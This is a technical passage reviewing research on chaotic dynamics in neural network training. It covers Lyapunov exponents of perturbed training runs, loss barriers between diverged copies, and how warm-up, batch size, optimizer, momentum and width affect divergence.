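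Herrmann and colleagues also state a theorem that the modified training rule prevents sufficiently close runs from separating exponentially. Their formula for how the difference between runs evolves leaves out changes in the set of removed directions. Two runs with slightly different weights have slightly different Hessians, so they remove slightly different directions, which could push them apart.

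### Perturbed copies at larger learning rates

Danovski and colleagues avoided batch noise by using the full dataset at every step, so each epoch was one step. Their 83-weight iris classifier behaved differently at each of three learning rates.

At 0.01 the loss fell steadily. Copies that started within $10^{-8}$ of the original in every weight sometimes moved towards it and sometimes away, but over the long run they slowly separated from it. The distance did not grow exponentially. It grew in much the same way for perturbations from $10^{-14}$ to $10^{-2}$, which counts against the idea that the larger perturbations had merely pushed some copies towards another minimum.

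Danovski and colleagues then considered whether the weights were wandering at random along flat directions of the loss. If so, some weights should have travelled a long way but ended near where they started, and they found no such weights. They favour the explanation that once a classifier gets its examples right, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by scaling up its outputs, which drives the weights outwards. Two copies of the network that move outwards in slightly different directions get steadily further apart without any exponential amplification.

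They also perturbed the network after 4,000 epochs. The distance then mostly stayed constant or shrank slowly, though it occasionally grew. This is roughly what one would expect near a surface of minima.

At a learning rate of 1, the network still learned, but its loss went up and down. Many copies now separated exponentially within the first 200 epochs. Danovski and colleagues tested 500 starting points with five copies each. They kept a result only if an exponential curve explained more than 90% of the variation ($R^2 > 0.9$) and the exponent was above 0.05 per epoch. About 90% of the starting points met both criteria. The mean exponent was 0.33, so the distance doubled about every two epochs. The estimate settled at this value as they made the initial perturbation smaller, which is expected if the growth is exponential.

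At a learning rate of 5, most runs learned little. The loss switched between a nearly regular three-step cycle and irregular stretches. A Lyapunov exponent estimated from one irregular stretch of the loss curve was significantly positive when the estimate started at some moments but not at others.

Jiménez-González and colleagues applied the method of perturbed copies to a larger network and scanned the learning rate more finely. The network had 64 hidden units and 50,890 weights, and trained on all 60,000 training images of MNIST, another set of handwritten digits. They used full-batch gradient descent from 50 starting points and initially perturbed each weight by up to $10^{-8}$. At a learning rate of 10, the distance between copies grew exponentially for about 30 epochs at a mean rate of 0.68.

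At small learning rates, no starting point showed exponential separation by the same two criteria. The share of starting points that did rose steeply between learning rates of 1 and 10, reaching nearly 100% at about 7.5. At 7.5 and 10, the sharpness later settled near $2/\eta$, so the burst of exponential separation came before training reached the edge of stability.

In an earlier test, Danovski and colleagues found a lower onset. They used a similar MNIST network, but with sigmoid instead of tanh activations and only 5,000 images, and saw exponential separation at learning rates from 0.1 to 5. At a learning rate of 1, the loss still fell smoothly, so copies of a network can separate exponentially without the loss curve showing it.

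### Other networks and the spread of final states

Jiménez-González and colleagues repeated their scan in several other settings:

- the iris task
- CIFAR-10, with a network of 789,258 weights
- MNIST with sigmoid or ReLU activations
- MNIST with two hidden layers of 32 units
- MNIST with two strengths of $\ell_2$ regularization
- MNIST with a convolutional network of 9,098 weights.

In each case, exponential separation appeared at higher learning rates, so the transition is unlikely to be specific to one dataset or activation function. However, all the tests used full-batch training at a constant learning rate.

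Most of them also used unusually large starting weights, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For a layer with 784 inputs, the software library PyTorch uses a standard deviation of about 0.02 by default, nearly 50 times smaller. Large weights push tanh units towards their limits of $-1$ and $1$, where the gradient almost vanishes, and this may be why the network tolerates a learning rate of 7.5. The numerical value of the onset therefore probably doesn't carry over to networks with standard starting weights. The transition itself seems more general, since the convolutional network also showed it despite starting with much smaller weights.

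In their 2026 follow-up, Jiménez-González and colleagues checked whether these findings hold when the network's roughly 50,000 weights at each epoch are reduced to a single number. They calculated the squared distance between the networks at every pair of epochs, then used multidimensional scaling to give each epoch a position on a line, preserving those distances as well as possible. Distances between these positions gave nearly the same curve of exponent against learning rate as distances between the full sets of weights.

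They also compared when the separation levels off with when the copies' test accuracies stop rising and falling together. In one example at a learning rate of 10, these times were 24 and 20 epochs. Across the 50 starting points, the two times had a correlation of 0.69. Exponential separation in weight space is therefore associated with a visible change in the networks' performance from epoch to epoch.

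For each learning rate, the follow-up also trained one network and 25 perturbed copies and averaged each run's number over its last 50 epochs. These averages stayed in a narrow range below a learning rate of about 7.5 and spread out considerably above it. An initial difference of $10^{-8}$ per weight can therefore still affect where a run ends, long after the exponential growth has stopped.

At a learning rate of 10, the researchers measured the gaps between neighbouring final values for 250 perturbed copies of each of ten starting networks. The typical gap differed between starting networks, but after they divided each set of gaps by its mean, the ten distributions were statistically indistinguishable. They interpret this as a common pattern in how the minima of the loss are arranged. However, they didn't confirm that the runs had reached minima, and networks with different final values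 could still give the same answers.

### Growth below the cut-off

The results conflict partly because Herrmann's local exponents cover a single step, whereas the later growth curves show how an actual difference between trajectories changes over many steps.

Requiring an exponent above 0.05 could also hide slow growth. With curvature $-1$ and a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies a difference by 1.01, so the exponent is only about 0.01. This would fail the test, even though the difference would grow about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps. The following table shows how strongly the cut-off depends on the learning rate if curvature is constant.

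| Learning rate | Exponent per step at curvature −1 | Negative curvature needed to exceed 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | −5.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | −0.51 |
| 1 | 0.69 | −0.051 |
| 10 | 2.40 | −0.0051 |

With a fixed cut-off, the same landscape can look regular at a small learning rate and chaotic at a large one, only because each step is longer. This may explain part of the transition in the MNIST experiments. A constant curvature of $-0.097$ would produce the exponent of 0.68 measured at a learning rate of 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, the same curvature would give an exponent of about 0.001, and a difference would take about 19,000 epochs to grow by a factor of $10^8$.

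Overshooting could also explain the measured rate, because a curvature of 0.30 gives the same exponent at a learning rate of 10. Unlike growth from negative curvature, overshooting disappears altogether at small enough learning rates. Multiplying the Jacobians from the first 30 epochs would show which mechanism is responsible, but Jiménez-González and colleagues measured only the distances between copies and the sharpness.

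The cut-off does not explain all of the difference, however. At a growth rate of 0.01 per epoch, a difference of $10^{-8}$ would reach order 1 in about 1,850 epochs. The iris runs at a learning rate of 0.01 lasted at least 4,000 epochs, and Danovski and colleagues saw slow, irregular separation rather than sustained exponential growth. They based their conclusion about small learning rates on these curves, not on the cut-off. They could still have missed a brief or weaker exponential phase.

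A more recent experiment found exponents in the range that the cut-off would hide. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a single-block transformer on sequences of 12 symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The runs used full-batch gradient descent at learning rates between 0.05 and 1.6. After training reached the edge of stability, Farid followed six difference vectors for 400 steps using exact Jacobians. The fastest-growing difference changed by a factor between 0.9998 and 1.019 every two steps, so the exponent was at most 0.0094 per step. At that rate, a difference grows about 43-fold in 400 steps. Farid describes the dynamics as neutral or weakly chaotic.

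In the same runs, a one-step measurement along the sharpest direction would overstate the sustained rate of divergence at least tenfold. The sharpness was 5% to 14% above $2/\eta$, which corresponds to local exponents of 0.10 to 0.25 along that direction. The sharpest direction typically turned by 86 degrees from one step to the next, so a difference that one step stretched strongly lay mostly outside the next step's sharpest direction.

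*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* measures sharpness by the logarithm of the largest factor by which a single step can stretch a small difference in weights. A positive average of this quantity over a run is weak evidence of chaos, because the average is only an upper limit on the Lyapunov exponent. A product of matrices cannot stretch a difference by more than the product of their largest stretches. The average also can't be negative in a network with a flat direction, because the stretch along that direction is exactly 1.

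The size of the exponent also depends on whether time is measured in steps or epochs. These are the same in full-batch training, but SGD takes many steps per epoch. With 100 batches per epoch, an exponent of 0.001 per step becomes 0.1 per epoch, which would pass the cut-off. In the runs by Herrmann and colleagues where the distance grew from 0.1 to about 1, its natural logarithm rose by only about 2.3. Even if this took just 1,000 steps, the average exponent was 0.0023 per step. Smaller perturbations might have grown by a larger factor, but numerical noise obscured them.

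The measurements suggest that small networks often have unstable directions at ordinary learning rates, but that differences between nearby training runs grow slowly. Fast exponential growth appears only at large learning rates and ends after a few dozen epochs. These growth rates may not apply to larger networks.

### Whether chaos speeds up training

Jiménez-González and colleagues also claim that the onset of chaos helps a network learn. As evidence, they report that the MNIST network reached 90% accuracy soonest at a learning rate of about 7.5, where exponential separation became nearly universal. They argue that training only follows the nearest downhill path when the learning rate is small and only explores when it is very large, and that the best rate balances the two. They connect this to the computer scientist Chris Langton's hypothesis that systems process information best at the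 edge of chaos, which here refers to chaos over training steps.

The coincidence recurs in their other tests, with some variation. With sigmoid activations, training was about equally fast over a wide range of learning rates and slowed only at rates above about 30. The fastest training with two hidden layers took about 20 times as many epochs as with one. The accuracy targets also differed, from 30% for CIFAR-10 to 90% for MNIST.

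The best learning rate would probably lie near an instability even if chaos had no benefit. Suppose a quadratic loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 10 in another. Gradient descent is stable below a learning rate of 0.2 and converges fastest at $2/11 \approx 0.18$, just short of that limit. Larger steps make faster progress until they start to overshoot. Chaos does not contribute to the speed, because nearby runs move closer together at every stable learning rate.

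The "onset" also spans a wide range of learning rates. In the MNIST scan, exponential separation started to appear at learning rates well below 7.5, and training was fastest where this separation had become nearly universal. In the earlier MNIST test by Danovski and colleagues, learning was still slow and steady at some learning rates with exponential separation, so sensitivity alone is not enough to make training fast.

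A better test would check whether, at the same learning rate, starting points with larger exponents reach 90% accuracy sooner. This would remove the effect of step size, which changes both speed and sensitivity in the published comparison. Another test could suppress the separation between trajectories without shortening the steps. Herrmann's removal experiment does not do this because it also deletes the movement.

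Jiménez-González and colleagues also propose using the transition to choose a learning rate before training begins. They would start with a rate at which no starting point shows exponential separation and one at which all do, then narrow the range between them. With 50 starting points, each trained alongside five copies for 30 epochs, testing a single learning rate would take 9,000 epochs of training. A smaller sample would reduce this, but an engineer can learn how fast a network trains at a given rate by training it once.

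## Perturbing one weight and training again

Lyapunov exponents measure how fast two training runs separate, but not whether they end as different models. To find that out, researchers copy a network partway through training, finish training the copies, and compare them.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used this method to study batch noise. They trained an image classifier for a chosen number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random order of images and random alterations to them. They then checked whether the two finished networks shared a basin.

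### Loss barriers and basins

Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the weights of two trained networks. Mixing them in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ gives a new network on the straight line between them, so the loss barrier is

$$B = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \big[ L(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha) L(\theta_B) \big]$$

For example, the double-well loss $\tfrac14 w^4 - \tfrac12 w^2$ has minima at $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, both with a loss of $-0.25$. The crest between them has a loss of 0, so the barrier is 0.25. Two runs that stop at 0.9 and 1.1 have no barrier, because the loss curves upwards everywhere between them.

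Frankle and colleagues instead subtract the plain average of the two networks' error rates, and *BUMP* (2026) subtracts the plain average of their losses. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.3, this version gives a barrier of at least 0.1 even when the loss changes steadily along the line, because the worse network's loss is 0.1 above the average. The two versions give about the same barrier when both networks have about the same loss, as they usually do in these experiments.

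A barrier describes the loss only along the straight line between two networks' weights. Frankle and colleagues expected curved paths of low loss to connect all the networks they compared, even those separated by high barriers. Researchers also measure the loss at a limited number of points on the line, so they could miss a narrow peak.

### The early sensitive period

When Frankle and colleagues split the copies at the very start, the networks halfway between them were usually useless. For every classifier except a small one for handwritten digits, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. Later splits lowered the barrier. Frankle and colleagues counted two copies as sharing a basin if the barrier in test error was below 2 percentage points:

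| Network | Images | Split after which copies share a basin |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | The start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10. When measured on ImageNet's training images instead of its test images, ResNet-50 copies had to be split later to meet the criterion, and Inception-v3 copies never met it in the range tested.

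Copies that split later also have less time to move apart, which could produce the same trend. To check this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning rate schedule after the split and trained every copy for a full-length run. The barriers were practically unchanged for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, so the state of the network at the split mattered more than the amount of training left.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, found that the barrier between ResNet-20 copies fell close to zero when the copies split after two to three epochs. They called the earlier period "chaotic", although they did not measure a Lyapunov exponent. The same pattern appeared at a constant learning rate, so later reductions in the learning rate do not explain it. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment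 with a 110-layer network and again found that later splits led to lower loss along the line between the copies.

Two networks in the same basin can still make different predictions. In experiments by Fort and colleagues, copies in one basin disagreed on some test images, and those that split later disagreed less. *Flat oceans* (2026) likewise reports that loss stayed low along the line between the weights of most pairs of small MNIST networks that came from a common checkpoint, even where the outputs varied noticeably.

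### A single disturbance

In these experiments, the copies trained on different batches, which kept adding new differences between them. Kwok and colleagues instead perturbed one copy once and trained the copies on the same batches, with the same image alterations and deterministic arithmetic. Without a perturbation, the copies stayed identical to the end of training.

Their main network was a version of ResNet-20 with about a million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps of SGD, raising the learning rate to 0.1 over the first 2% of steps and then lowering it linearly. They measured the size of each perturbation relative to the network's random starting weights, so 0.01 means a displacement 1% as long as the vector of starting weights. They moved the weights either in a random direction or along the gradient of one extra batch, which imitates ordinary training noise.

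At the start of training, a perturbation of 0.01% in either direction led to a large barrier between the finished networks. Kwok and colleagues then applied changes of this relative size to fewer weights, and eventually to just one, which still reliably produced a barrier. In a network with a million weights, changing one by 0.01% of its typical size moves the weight vector by about $10^{-4}/\sqrt{10^6} = 10^{-7}$ of its initial length, less than the differences caused by hardware noise.

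The sensitivity fell quickly. At step 125, only 0.5% of the way through training, the same small perturbations had much less effect. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% of the starting scale produced a barrier. The direction of the perturbation also began to matter, and batch perturbations produced larger barriers than random ones.

The early change probably occurs because the first steps amplify differences. By step 125, a copy perturbed at the start differs from the original by some amount, and from then on the pair behaves exactly as if someone had introduced that difference at step 125. A new perturbation of the original size has much less effect at that point, so the first 125 steps must have enlarged the original difference or turned it towards a more sensitive direction. A falling learning rate cannot explain the early change, because the learning rate was still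 rising at step 125.

The same argument gives a rough size for the amplification. The single-weight change begins at $10^{-7}$ of the starting scale. To produce a barrier, it must be equivalent to a perturbation of about $10^{-1}$ by the halfway point. It has therefore grown about a million-fold in 12,500 steps, unless its direction has become unusually sensitive. Linear growth would increase it only 12,500-fold, but quadratic growth would be enough, so the calculation does not prove that the growth is exponential.

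### Are the final networks really different?

Kwok and colleagues compared the finished networks by weight distance, by the loss barrier on the training data before and after matching the neurons, and by the similarity of their internal representations. Weight distance is the easiest to relate to Lyapunov exponents, but it is a poor measure of how differently two networks behave. In one of the fine-tuning experiments, for example, the copies ended about 40 units apart with no loss barrier between them.

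A barrier can also be misleading, because it depends on the order of the hidden units. Suppose a network has two hidden units that compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and it outputs the first minus the second, which equals $x$. Swapping the two units, along with their outgoing weights, gives a different list of weights but the same function. Halfway between the two lists, every weight is the average of $1$ and $-1$, which is zero, so the network returns zero for every input and the barrier is high even though the two original networks are equivalent.

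*BUMP* describes earlier work by Ainsworth and colleagues in which reordering one network's neurons reduced the barrier between separately trained networks to zero. Kwok and colleagues used the same method, which looks for the neuron order that minimizes the distance between the two networks' weights, but it did not reduce their barriers at all.

The likely reason is that their copies began with the same neurons in the same order. A tiny perturbation leaves that correspondence almost intact at first, and corresponding neurons then learn different things. Two networks with independent starting weights have no natural correspondence between their neurons, so matching has more to correct. Some reordering did occur in the perturbed copies, and pairs with higher barriers tended to have slightly fewer neurons in their original positions, but undoing the reordering did not change the barrier.

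Matching can still fail for technical reasons. It minimizes the distance between weights, so a different ordering of the neurons might give a lower barrier. Mixing two correctly matched networks can also reduce the variation in their internal signals, which *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) lists among the known limits of alignment. Kwok and colleagues partly guarded against such problems by using layer normalization, which rescales the signals for each image separately and needs no correction after mixing.

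Comparing internal representations avoids the matching problem because reordering neurons does not affect the result. For each network, the method measures how similarly the last block responds to every pair of images in a set of 1,000, then compares the two networks' sets of similarities. The result is an angle from 0° for equivalent representations to 90° for unrelated ones. Angles were larger for earlier and larger perturbations, and for pairs of networks with higher barriers.

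Pairs with larger angles also gave better test accuracy when Kwok and colleagues averaged their outputs. This is good evidence that the networks had learned different functions, because averaging two networks that make the same mistakes would not help. Pairs without a barrier still had angles above zero, so smaller differences between networks can exist without producing a barrier.

### The missing exponential growth

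Kwok and colleagues also tracked the weight distance and the barrier during training. Neither grew exponentially throughout. If small differences had grown that way, the distance would have formed a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Kwok and colleagues averaged the curves for perturbations of different sizes because they were nearly indistinguishable.

They present this as evidence against a simple dynamical-systems account, in which the distance after $t$ steps satisfies

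$$\|\theta_t - \theta_t'\| \le \|\varepsilon\|\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation and $\lambda$ comes from the strongest stretching at any step. But this is only an upper limit, and slower growth is consistent with it. The result does rule out one constant growth rate that lasts for the whole run.

The barrier is also unsuited to measuring a growth rate. It stays at exactly zero, however fast two copies separate, until there is a region of negative curvature between them. It then grows at a different rate from the distance. If the curvature is a constant $-h$, for example, copies a distance $d$ apart have a barrier of $hd^2/8$.

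The overlap between the curves is more informative. While the difference between two copies is small enough for the tangent equation to hold, the distance at every step is proportional to the initial perturbation, whether or not the growth is exponential. A perturbation a thousand times larger should therefore produce a curve a thousand times higher. Curves that coincide must come mostly from a later stage, when the copies are too far apart for the tangent equation to hold, or from another disturbance that has replaced the original one.

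The overlap cannot be complete, because a 10% perturbation halfway through training produces a barrier and smaller ones do not. In a 2024 workshop version of the work, Kwok and colleagues reported that both distance and barrier increase with perturbation size. Size probably matters least at the start of training, when even the smallest perturbation leads to a large barrier.

#### Growth that ends too early to see

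Rapid exponential growth followed by saturation would explain the overlap. Suppose differences grow exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per step until they are about as large as the starting weights. A perturbation of $10^{-4}$ takes 92 steps to reach that size, and the single-weight change of $10^{-7}$ takes 161. This 69-step gap is less than 0.3% of the 25,000-step run, so on a plot of the whole run, both curves would seem to jump at the start and then follow the same slow rise.

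Jiménez-González and colleagues recorded this shape in their MNIST classifier, but they used a learning rate of 10, whereas the ResNet-20 runs began with learning rates close to zero. Liu and colleagues also found, in language-model training, that some distances after 200 steps hardly depended on the size of the perturbation. They interpreted this as saturation, and in a later test they measured growth over the first 20 steps instead.

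Amplification this strong is possible even during the warm-up. Over the first 500 steps, the learning rates of the ResNet-20 run add up to about 25. Without momentum, a steady curvature of $-0.55$ along the difference between the two runs would multiply that difference by about $e^{25 \times 0.55}$, or nearly a million. Kwok and colleagues did not measure the curvature in that direction, so this calculation shows only that such amplification does not require extreme curvature.

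#### Rounding error

Rounding could also make the size of a small perturbation irrelevant. With deterministic arithmetic, two copies of a network have the same rounding errors until a perturbation makes the copies differ. In 32-bit arithmetic, each error is up to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ of the number being rounded, which is close to the relative size of the single-weight change. In a test with very small perturbations to the normalization layers, Kwok and colleagues attribute some unexpectedly high barriers to numerical instability.

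Sun, Lao and colleagues (2022) show in *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis* that rounding errors can affect a network's final test accuracy. They multiplied each gradient by an odd number and divided the learning rate by the same number, which changes only the rounding. With every random seed fixed, the accuracy still varied about as much as it did with different batch noise. A suitable learning rate removed the effect. They attribute the variation to local instabilities that grow until nonlinear effects limit them, which is close to the saturation account.

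However, rounding errors cannot explain the divergence on their own. Without amplification, 25,000 errors of $6 \times 10^{-8}$ would add up to only 0.0015 of the network's size, even if they all pointed in the same direction. Rounding also cannot explain why perturbations of 1% or 10%, which are more than 100,000 times larger than the rounding errors, lead to the same curve as far smaller perturbations.

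#### Growth that is never exponential

The copies may also separate more slowly than any exponential. A steady drift and a random walk, like those Herrmann and colleagues fitted to their small networks, could produce the slow part of the ResNet-20 curves. This can happen even when both copies train on the same batches, because once they are far apart, the same batch gives them different gradients and the batch noise no longer cancels.

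Slow growth from the first step fits the evidence less well, because small differences would still be proportional to the initial perturbation. ReLU units can be an exception, because their slope jumps from 0 to 1 when their input crosses zero. Two copies on opposite sides of a jump can therefore receive gradients that differ by a fixed amount, no matter how close the copies are. Whether these jumps matter in practice is an open question.

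#### A measurement that would decide

The most useful test would record the weight distance at every step for the first few hundred steps, on a logarithmic scale, for perturbations spanning many powers of ten. Repeating it in 64-bit arithmetic would reveal the part played by rounding. The explanations predict different results while the copies are still close together:

| Explanation | Shape on a logarithmic scale | Perturbation ten times smaller | 64-bit arithmetic |
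|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth, then saturation | Roughly straight rise that bends over | Same slope, later bend | Little change |
| Rounding error sets the distance | Quick rise to a minimum level | Same minimum level | Much lower minimum level |
| Non-exponential growth of small differences | Slope falls from the start | Curve ten times lower | Little change |

The rising learning rate would bend even an exponential curve upwards during the warm-up, so the test should also include a run at a constant learning rate. Higher precision would also make it easier to tell an exponential from a steep power of time. A perturbation of $10^{-4}$ can grow only about 10,000-fold before it saturates, but with 64-bit arithmetic the copies could start $10^{-12}$ apart, which would leave a much longer stretch of growth to fit.

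To measure growth later in training, an experimenter could move the perturbed copy back towards the original whenever the distance between them became too large, and record how much the distance had grown each time. This would keep the difference small enough for the tangent equation to remain accurate throughout the run. If amplification causes the early sensitive period, the growth rate should be highest in the first few hundred steps and fall soon afterwards.

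## Which training settings make runs diverge more

Changing a single weight at the start of training can lead ResNet-20 to a different final model, but that result comes from one training recipe. Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment with other recipes, again measuring the loss barrier between the trained copies.

The standard recipe used SGD with a 2% warm-up, batches of 128 images and no weight decay. The other recipes mostly changed one setting, but the length of training often changed with it:

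| Recipe | Steps | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25,000 | 64 |
| Warm-up over 20% of steps | 25,000 | 64 |
| Batches of 512 | 10,000 | 102 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | 20,000 | 51 |
| SGD with weight decay | 20,000 | 51 |
| ResNet-8, a shallower and wider network | 25,000 | 64 |
| ResNet-8 with warm-up over 20% of steps | 25,000 | 64 |

All the networks reached similar test accuracies (88% to 90%) and training losses, so the differences in barriers are not due to some recipes failing to learn. Kwok and colleagues ran each configuration with three seeds. They plot the barriers for many perturbation sizes and times rather than giving one number per recipe, so the comparison shows the direction of each effect more clearly than its size.

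Using a shallow, wide network lowered barriers more than any other single change. A longer warm-up also lowered them, but Adam raised them. Combining the shallow, wide network with the longer warm-up lowered barriers more than either did alone, but perturbations at the very start of training still led to barriers.

### Warm-up

The standard run takes 500 steps to reach its peak learning rate, and the run with the longer warm-up takes 5,000. At step 125 their learning rates are 0.025 and 0.0025.

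The learning rates add up to the same total in both runs, despite the longer warm-up in one. Each rate rises linearly to 0.1 and then falls linearly to zero, so it averages 0.05 wherever the peak lies and adds up to 1,250 over 25,000 steps. At small learning rates, the growth caused by a constant negative curvature depends only on this sum, so a longer warm-up would only delay it. The lower barriers therefore suggest that the size of individual early steps matters, either because large steps overshoot or because they take the network into a more sensitive region.

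A model with two weights shows how overshooting can amplify differences between runs early in training. Farid runs gradient descent on the loss $\tfrac12(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$ at a learning rate of 0.95, starting near $w_1 = 1.6$ and $w_2 = 0.4$. The minima form a curved valley. The curvature across the valley is about 2.7 at the start, above the stability limit of 2.1, so the first steps overshoot and the loss rises tenfold. The weights then settle further along the valley, where the curvature is 2.01.

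According to the tangent equation, a small difference in $w_2$ grows about tenfold in the first four steps of this run. With a very small learning rate, the same difference would shrink to about a quarter of its initial size by the end of training. But the slow run would reach a minimum with a curvature of 3.1 and become unstable there if the learning rate later rose to 0.95. In this model, a warm-up could therefore postpone the overshooting without preventing it.

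*Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023), by Altıntaş and colleagues, compared networks that started from the same weights but received different batches. According to Kwok and colleagues' summary, lower learning rates, larger batches and warm-up all made the networks more likely to end in the same basin.

Kwok and colleagues also cite *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (Vlaar and Frankle, 2021) as consistent with their results. That study varied the data, initialization, optimizer and architecture, but it measured the loss along the straight line between a single network's initial and final weights. A barrier on that line is only indirect evidence about whether two runs would diverge.

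### Batch size

Larger batches should help two copies stay closer together when they train on different batches. Averaging over four times as many examples halves the typical random error in the gradient, so each step adds a smaller new difference between the copies. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) describes the earlier findings as showing that large batches and small learning rates counteract the noise of SGD.

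This does not show that larger batches make the update map less sensitive. If a map doubles every difference, halving the noise delays the separation by only one step. Kwok and colleagues avoid this problem by giving both copies the same batches, but their results are contradictory. In the main text they report that larger batches improve stability, but in an appendix they report that larger batches raise the barriers.

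Training length also complicates the comparison. The learning rates sum to 500 in the run with batches of 512, compared with 1,250 in the standard run. Without momentum, a constant curvature of $-0.01$ would amplify a difference about 150-fold in the first run and 270,000-fold in the second, even if batch size itself had no effect. Kwok and colleagues found no relation between training time and barriers across their recipes, but with so few recipes this is weak evidence.

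Theory also does not settle whether larger batches make runs diverge more or less. Mulayoff and Michaeli's result implies that larger batches are at least as stable near a minimum, because reducing the batch size can never raise the largest stable learning rate. But batch size also affects which regions a run visits. In *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, Agarwala and Pennington (2024) analyse a simple model in which random batches slow the rise in sharpness. Large batches would then vary less from step to step but lead the network into regions of higher curvature. Which effect is stronger may depend on when the perturbation occurs.

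### Adam and weight decay

Kwok and colleagues consistently report that Adam makes training less stable than SGD, with higher barriers and larger distances between the final weights. They suggest that Adam affects the sharpness of the loss, and also that the noise of SGD steers it away from regions of high curvature, but they tested neither explanation.

The result fits the prediction that Adam can strongly amplify differences in weights with small gradients. The effect is especially abrupt at the first step, when Adam's two averages contain only one gradient. Each weight then moves by almost exactly the learning rate, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. If a perturbation flips the sign of a tiny gradient, that weight moves the other way in the perturbed copy, however small the original difference was. Warm-up limits the resulting gap between the copies because the first learning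 rate is close to zero.

However, the comparison used only one learning rate for each optimizer. Adam's learning rate of 0.003 has no exact equivalent for SGD, so Adam's higher barriers could partly be due to an effectively higher learning rate. Comparing the optimizers over a range of learning rates would show whether Adam is less stable even when both learn equally fast.

The main text and the appendix are again inconsistent on weight decay. The main text lists it among the settings that reduce stability, but the appendix describes slightly more stability, particularly just after initialization.

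Weight decay has little direct effect on divergence. At each step it shrinks every weight, and so the difference between two copies, by a fraction $\eta\kappa$. With a typical strength of $\kappa = 10^{-4}$ and learning rates that add up to 1,000 over the run, this reduces the difference by about 10%. Momentum of 0.9 would make the effective steps ten times larger and the reduction about 63%. Either reduction is negligible compared with the roughly million-fold amplification that the single-weight experiment implies.

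Weight decay could have a larger indirect effect because these networks use layer normalization. When a normalization layer rescales a layer's signals, halving all the weights that produce those signals leaves the output unchanged but quadruples the curvature with respect to those weights. A perturbation of fixed size also becomes larger relative to the weights as they shrink. Kwok and colleagues scale their perturbations to the starting weights, so weight decay could make training look more stable at first and less stable later. This might reconcile the two reports, but nobody has tested it.

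### Momentum

Few experiments have measured how momentum affects divergence. In theory, momentum makes differences between runs grow faster under negative curvature if the learning rate stays the same, mainly because it lengthens the steps. Multiplying the learning rate by $1 - \beta$, where $\beta$ is the momentum coefficient, almost removes this effect when the learning rate is small. With a curvature of $-1$ and an effective learning rate of 0.01, a difference grows by 1.00% per step without momentum and by 0.92% with $\beta = 0.9$.

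*The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for training in general. Its theory suggests that SGD behaves similarly with and without momentum at small learning rates where gradient noise is the main source of instability. But two training methods can behave alike on average and still amplify a particular difference between runs at different rates.

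Herrmann and colleagues compared perturbed copies with and without momentum. The copies ended further apart in the experiments that included this comparison, but those experiments also varied the architecture, so momentum may not be the cause. Longer steps can also increase the final distance without causing exponential growth.

*Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) raised the momentum coefficient to 0.95 while keeping the learning rate at 0.18. Training became more unstable than at lower momentum, with 14 loss spikes between steps 10 and 169. The study also computed the Jacobian of the update for the weights and the optimizer's memory together. Its largest eigenvalue reached a magnitude of 1.28 at step 100, so a difference along the corresponding eigenvector would grow by 28% in that step. The magnitude later fell to between 1.00 and 1.01.

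Eigenvalues can understate short-term growth in training with momentum, because the eigenvectors are no longer perpendicular. The difference between two runs can have two large components that almost cancel at first. As these components change at different rates, they stop cancelling, and the difference grows for a while even if every eigenvalue is below 1. The study's measure of this effect rose to between 5 and 50 times its stable level during the instability.

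However, that experiment did not track two nearby runs, and raising momentum at a fixed learning rate also increased the effective step size. A cleaner experiment would train perturbed copies at several momentum coefficients while keeping the effective step size, $\eta/(1-\beta)$, constant.

### Width and almost linear training

Theory gives a clear reason why very wide networks should not be chaotic. In a wide network, tiny changes in many weights can together produce a large change in the output. If every weight moves only slightly, the slope of the output with respect to each weight barely changes during training. The output for an input $x$ is then almost a linear function of the weights:

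$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point. The network can still be a complicated function of its input. For a squared-error loss $\tfrac12\sum_i (f_i - y_i)^2$, the Hessian has two parts:

$$H = \sum_i \nabla f_i\,\nabla f_i^\top + \sum_i (f_i - y_i)\,\nabla^2 f_i$$

The first part of the Hessian never produces negative curvature. The second part can, but it vanishes if the output is linear in the weights. The Hessian is then constant, and the loss either curves upward or is flat in each direction. At any learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness, the difference between two copies of the network shrinks along the curved directions and stays the same along the flat ones, so the largest Lyapunov exponent is zero.

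A small linear network shows how negative curvature fades with width. Suppose it has $n$ hidden units and computes

$$f = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n a_i w_i$$

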